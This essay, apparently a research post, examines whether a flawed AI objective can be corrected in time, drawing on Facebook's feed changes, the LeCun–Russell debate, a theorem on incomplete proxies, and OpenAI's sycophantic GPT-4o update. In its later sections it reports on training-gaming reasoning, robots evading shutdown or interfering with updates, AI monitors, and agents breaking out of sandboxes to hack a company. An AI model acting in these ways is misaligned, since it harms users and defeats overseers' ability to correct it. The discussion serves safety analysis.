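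Chiou and Tucker found no measurable effect from the promotion of friends' posts, the change that had frightened publishers. Their best estimate is a fall of about 4% in visits, but the margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 19% to a rise of 14%, and the data end two months after the change, so a sizeable effect is still possible. They suggest that it may be easier to identify posts that nearly everyone dislikes than posts that people will find meaningful. If so, LeCun's clickbait example is a relatively easy case of correction, and replacing a whole objective is harder.

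### Friends' posts

LeCun's 2019 list of fixes included favouring content shared by friends. In January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at friends' content, and 7% of their time on Instagram. The US District Court for the District of Columbia reported these figures in its ruling in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, had accused Meta of buying Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends. The court ruled for Meta, largely because its apps had become so similar to TikTok and YouTube.

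Meta divides what it shows people into connected content, which comes from accounts the user has befriended or followed, and unconnected content, which a recommendation algorithm chooses from other accounts. Reels, the short videos that Meta added to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, are entirely unconnected and are now the most-used part of Facebook. The share of their Facebook time that Americans spent on friends' content fell by almost a quarter between January 2023 and January 2025, while the share they spent on Reels more than doubled.

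The court gave several reasons for the shift:

- Smartphones made it easy to keep up with friends in group chats, so people posted less in public, and public posting gradually went out of fashion.
- Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video.
- Recommendation algorithms became much better at finding videos that suited each user.
- Many people's lists of Facebook friends were out of date and full of people they no longer cared about.
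- TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, drew users away, and Meta copied it to keep them.

Facebook seems to have moved away from friends' posts because it had fewer of them to show and a competitor had found something that held people's attention better, not because it quietly restored the old objective once the public stopped paying attention. One internal document called it "almost impossible" to increase the number of friends' posts in the feed. But Meta also chose to fill the gap with Reels, even though Reels carried fewer ads and reduced its revenue in the short term.

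Whether users are worse off is harder to say. They told Meta in surveys that they wanted more content from their friends, but the court gave more weight to what they did. When Facebook raised the amount of friends' content in some feeds by 20% and cut it by 20% in others, time on Facebook hardly changed in either group. When Instagram withheld Reels from a control group, the users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app, and Facebook got similar results. The court concluded that Meta was giving its customers what they wanted.

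That is a reasonable way to argue in a monopoly case, but it doesn't settle whether the new feed is better for people. It uses time spent as a proxy for what they want, which is one of the proxies LeCun said Facebook had abandoned. Facebook adopted MSI partly to reduce passive viewing, yet seven years later Americans spent most of their time on Facebook watching videos. The friends experiment also suggests that Facebook could have shown at least some users more of their friends' posts without reducing the time they spent on it.

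### Time spent

LeCun's other example was that Facebook had stopped using time spent as a criterion. Zuckerberg testified similarly on 18 February 2026, in a Los Angeles trial over claims that Instagram and YouTube were designed to addict children. According to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), he said the company once had goals for time, but he later decided "I didn't want our teams to have specific goals around time". The teams focused on "utility and value" instead.

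The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury internal "milestones" for Instagram, under which daily use would rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg denied that these reflected an effort to maximise scrolling. He called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, since people tend to do more of what is useful to them. Lanier asked whether people might also do more of something because they were addicted. Zuckerberg said this "can be true" but that he didn't think it applied here.

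The testimony and the milestones can both be accurate. A company can stop rewarding its teams for increasing the time people spend and still forecast that time, or hope that it goes up. Neither the teams' rewards nor the forecasts show how much weight the ranking software gives to time spent. The milestones are also for Instagram, whereas LeCun was talking about Facebook.

The court in the FTC case was blunter about the company as a whole, writing that Meta's goal is to get people to spend "as much time on its apps as possible" and that it tunes its algorithms to show users what they most want to see. The court wrote this while explaining why Meta would have no reason to hide friends' posts that people wanted. It was describing the company's commercial aim, and it did not find that the feed's ranking score consists of predicted minutes. Still, Meta apparently wants as much of its users' time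 as it can get, whatever weight time spent now has in the feed, which fits Russell's remark that the feed belongs to a company with a fixed objective of its own.

### Fixes that Facebook reversed

In other cases the company clearly undid its own changes. The break-glass measures of 2020 were meant to be temporary, and Bagchi and colleagues estimate that their effect on untrustworthy news had ended by early March 2021. The researchers suggest that such a ranking might be worth keeping permanently, and they cite Jeff Horwitz's book *Broken Code*, in which some employees said that Facebook dropped the safeguards for the sake of growth.

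A longer-lasting change began in 2021, when Facebook started showing people less news and political content. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, tracked 40 American news organisations and found that reactions to their posts fell by about 78% over those years, although the organisations posted no less. Reactions to non-news pages, such as those of shops and sports leagues, rose. The policy reduced reactions to low-quality news sources especially sharply, but it also hid a lot of good journalism, so it was at best a mixed correction. Meta ended it in January 2025, after Donald Trump's election, and reactions to news rose again, most of all for low-quality sources.

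These reversals show the drawback of machines being easy to edit, which LeCun counted as an advantage. A company that can fix its ranking in an afternoon can undo the fix just as quickly, and outsiders may not find out. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 emergency changes took effect or what each of them did.

### Pressure from outside

The FTC's case might have forced Meta to change, but it was about competition, not what the feed maximises, and competition from TikTok was one reason friends' posts were pushed out of the feed. Other legal pressure followed in 2026, with a verdict in the Los Angeles trial in March and, in August, a nuisance order in New Mexico and a settlement with 47 states. Such measures correct an objective only if they change how the software ranks posts. Damages make a harmful design more expensive but let the company choose the replacement, and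 time limits shorten children's visits without changing what the feed selects.

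## When a wrong objective in a more capable AI could still be corrected

Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding angry reactions, and it could afford to take that long. Whether the owner of a more capable system could do the same depends on four conditions. Correction is enough if:

1. The fault shows in time. Somebody has to see the damage and trace it to the objective before it is too late to act.
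2. The people in charge want to fix it, even when the fix costs them money, users or a lead over competitors.
3. They can still change the system.
4. People can repair the harm done so far, or at least bear it.

One failure is enough to keep a wrong objective from being corrected. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell gave climate change as an example. He wrote that fossil-fuel companies had anticipated global warming five decades earlier and campaigned to keep burning carbon. People knew about the fault and roughly how to fix it, but the companies with the most power over it did not want to.

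### A theorem about incomplete objectives

The formal result closest to the dispute comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a paper from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. It models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but the possible states of the world are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot has no access to the person's utility and keeps changing the world to increase its own objective.

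Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. U is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the AI's objective because these are harder to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, so U is 18.8. As the software shifts attention towards the proxy, U first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls. By the time revenue and engagement reach their maximum of about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are at zero and U is 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 6 to 14.1, so anyone watching only the proxy would see steady improvement.

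The loss stops there because, with squares, lowering an attribute below zero frees no more attention. The general theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources. It also assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute brings less and less benefit for its cost. Under these assumptions, for any level of utility, however bad, endless optimisation of the proxy ends up below that level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy and every method of optimising it.

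The mistake in the objective can be small. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an objective wrongly gives a useful intermediate step one-twentieth of the reward for the real goal. After reaching the goal, the machine must wait a very long time before it can earn any more reward, so its best policy is to stay at the intermediate step forever.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person step in at regular intervals to replace the proxy or switch the robot off. With no further assumptions this doesn't help much. The robot might destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. But they proved that regular updates guarantee improvement, up to a point, if:

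- the robot wastes nothing, and lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy;
- the person can see the state of the world and always builds the proxy from the J attributes that matter most at that moment;
- the robot changes the world slowly enough. If its speed is at most ε and the person steps in every δ units of time, it can move a distance of at most εδ between updates, and within that distance a gain in the proxy must still be a gain in U;
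- the robot does not interfere with the updates.

The theorem about endless optimisation supports Russell, since it gives a precise reason not to build a powerful machine around a fixed objective. The result about updates supports LeCun, because it shows that a series of incomplete objectives can be good enough, so nobody has to write down everything people value. But the two men's disagreement is largely about the assumptions behind that result. If a system becomes ten times as fast, people have to update it ten times as often, which is a mathematical version of Bengio's 2019 worry about shrinking warning time. Facebook also couldn't observe the state of the world well enough, because it had no good measure of well-being and used comments instead.

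Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that a robot does no such damage if it leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Russell had similarly suggested in the thread that systems should be "minimally invasive" and leave alone anything whose value is unclear. But the robot would then have to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down.

### How a delay turns into harm

The numbers below are invented to illustrate why the same delay in correction can be tolerable for one system and disastrous for another. In one case, a faulty objective does 1 unit of harm a month. In the other, the harm starts at the same rate, but the rate doubles every four months, perhaps because the system is spreading or becoming more capable.

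| Correction lag | Total harm at a steady rate | Total harm if the rate doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 12 months | 12 | 28 |
| 36 months | 36 | 2,044 |

The growth rate makes no difference if the lag is a few days, but it makes the harm nearly 57 times as large if the lag is three years.

Suppose nobody can undo the harm once the total passes 100 units. At the steady rate, this takes more than eight years, so a company as slow as Facebook would still correct its objective in time. At the doubling rate, it takes about 18.5 months. Making society ten times as robust, with a threshold of 1,000 units, adds only about 13 months.

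Harm may also come all at once. If a single action can cross the threshold, a three-day delay in correcting the objective can be as bad as a three-year delay. People would then have to find the fault before they deploy the system, which is a different process from the one LeCun described in 2019.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

A faulty ChatGPT update is the best recent parallel to Facebook's angry-reaction weight, and OpenAI removed the update within days. OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers with several reward signals and adjusting the model to produce more of the higher-rated ones. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The new version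 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI launched it, and later said this was "the wrong call". The trial had much the same flaw as Zuckerberg's condition for changes to MSI, because OpenAI was using users' approval to judge a model it had trained partly on users' approval.

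The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted roughly five days.

OpenAI had several advantages over Facebook. A user could see the flattery in a single conversation, whereas Facebook's researchers had to compare reactions across large numbers of posts. The flattery also drew press attention. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called it "a big story" and said several journalists had contacted him. OpenAI also had an older version ready, so it could remove the fault before it understood the cause.

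The rollback could not undo any harm to users who had already acted on bad advice in the few days the update was live. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but OpenAI gave no estimate of that harm. It promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let testers' doubts block a launch even when the metrics were good, but it still described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as often useful. An update half as flattering might have passed the same tests and stayed in use much longer.

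The case supports LeCun's claim that companies correct faults quickly, when the fault is obvious and the company can revert the change. It also supports Russell's account of how such faults arise, since six years after the thread a competent company again put a poor proxy into a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

### Whether people can still change the system

Restoring an old version is easier than writing a better objective, especially for a language model. When Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero, its engineers could calculate from the formula how each post's score would change. OpenAI can change its mix of reward signals just as directly, but it has to train and test the model to learn the effect. Each part of OpenAI's April update had looked beneficial on its own.

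In slides from January 2024, LeCun (2024) called language models "not controllable" and said that fixing this would require a major redesign. He reasoned that if each token, roughly a word, has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1% and n at 100, that is about 37%. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but current models often do. By October 2026 LeCun seemed less pessimistic. At an event in Seoul, he said developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean). Still, in 2019 he argued that engineers can edit a machine's objective directly, and by his own account the most widely used kind of AI does not work that way.

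A fault may also outlast the model it began in. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers specify for today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones, even though developers call these specifications provisional. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) reported for the safety organisation Apollo Research that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons about how its actions in training will shape later models. If a model used such reasoning to protect a bad objective, retraining would correct that objective less reliably.

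Faults are harder to correct in the open models that LeCun supports. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because the model ran on servers it controlled. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned the US Congress in 2023 that nobody can take such a model back. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to stay in control. LeCun makes a better argument in an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he says that researchers who work in secret fool themselves because nobody can challenge their results. Open weights probably do help outsiders find faults, but a developer who fixes a fault cannot make everyone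 use the fixed version.

### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun's long-term answer is a different kind of machine, which he calls objective-driven AI. Its core is a world model, which predicts how an action would change the world. The machine searches for a series of actions predicted to achieve its goal without breaking its guardrails, the limits people set. In principle, engineers could add a guardrail that would apply to the next plan without retraining, which would make LeCun's claim about direct editing much more convincing. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a talk in which he said such systems would be safe by construction and compared the risk to that of flying.

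LeCun defended this design against Bengio in February 2026. By LeCun's account, Bengio had said at a summit in Delhi that AI should make predictions without any goal, like an idealised scientist, because goals could give it dangerous drives. Fortune (2026) had reported a month earlier that Bengio was "very confident" that developers could build AI without hidden goals. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces LeCun's reply, in which he said that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He wrote that language models are unsafe because they have no objective and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. In his view, AI should be able only to fulfil the goals people give it, within guardrails that it "*must*" obey.

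Even if the construction works, it guarantees only that the machine obeys the guardrails as people wrote them. A guardrail protects only what somebody thought of and could measure, and the world model has to predict correctly when a plan would break it. Everything else is unprotected, like the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A rule against disabling the off switch would stop Russell's coffee robot from pressing its button, but it might not stop the robot from persuading its owner to go away for the weekend. LeCun would presumably then add another rule, which his design would make easier, but people would still have to notice the gap in time.

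### Using AI to police AI

In the 2019 thread, Bengio suggested that future systems might be clever enough to foil attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that people could then build equally powerful AI to set those objectives. He wrote that a machine designed only to neutralise a dangerous one would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. He compared such systems to police for machines, with no authority over people. They would help most with noticing faults, since software can watch another system continuously and at the same speed.

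LeCun also compared the idea of an AI police force to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that training the first network against a fixed discriminator does not work because it ends up producing a single kind of output that the discriminator accepts. An AI police force with a fixed definition of bad behaviour could fail in the same way and would also need correcting. Bengio called this a reason for more research, not for giving up. That seems right, because an imperfect monitor can still shorten the correction lag if people also check it.

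### Resilience, warning shots and a single try

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case for correction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Before a company gives a system control over anything important, it will usually want to see the system work reliably where mistakes do little harm, and a machine that takes instructions too literally should fail at that stage. Companies can also limit a system's permissions, monitor it and install fail-safes. They also recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause, since nobody can foresee every fault.

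This is a stronger argument than LeCun's about stupidity, because it relies on ordinary commercial caution rather than engineers' foresight. But slow adoption offers less protection when a company changes a product people already use, as Facebook did with its feed and OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Testing can itself go wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and said the agents should have been in sandboxes, sealed-off test environments, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right, and better security is the kind of measure Narayanan and Kapoor favour. He also said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", which is how Russell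 expects a misaligned objective to cause harm.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treated correction as a separate step in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated that if misaligned AI systems sought power and did more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage, there would be a 40% chance that people would fail to contain the problem and permanently lose control of the future. He therefore thought it more likely than not that humanity would avoid that outcome, even after such a disaster. Smaller failures might serve as warnings, but Carlsmith pointed out that people would also need a solution that works on more capable systems, and would have to hold those systems back until they had one, despite competition. A quick patch might remove the visible symptoms without fixing the cause.

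Carlsmith's 40% is a judgement, and a more optimistic reader could reasonably choose a lower figure. A trillion-dollar disaster would give governments and companies a far stronger reason to act than Facebook had. The harms from Facebook's feed were spread thinly over many people and hard to measure, so its record may make correction look slower than it would be in an emergency. But a stronger reason to act helps only if people can tell what caused the disaster and can still stop it.

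In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that engineers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and must then rely on them for AI that is strong enough. If the methods fail at that point, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs, however much they tested it on the ground.

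LeCun rejects the idea of such a sudden jump. In Seoul he said that AI improves gradually across many fields, so an all-powerful machine cannot suddenly appear and take over. *LeCun at AI India Impact Summit* (Deepali, 2026) reports that he had also told the Delhi summit that human-level AI would arrive gradually. If he is right, each generation of AI gives people practice on something only slightly weaker than the next. Gradual progress makes a second try more likely but doesn't guarantee one, because a machine that behaves well while people can still stop it may behave differently once they can't. However, to show that everyone will die, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show both that there will be no second try and that the first will almost certainly fail, and people have occasionally got a space probe right the first time.
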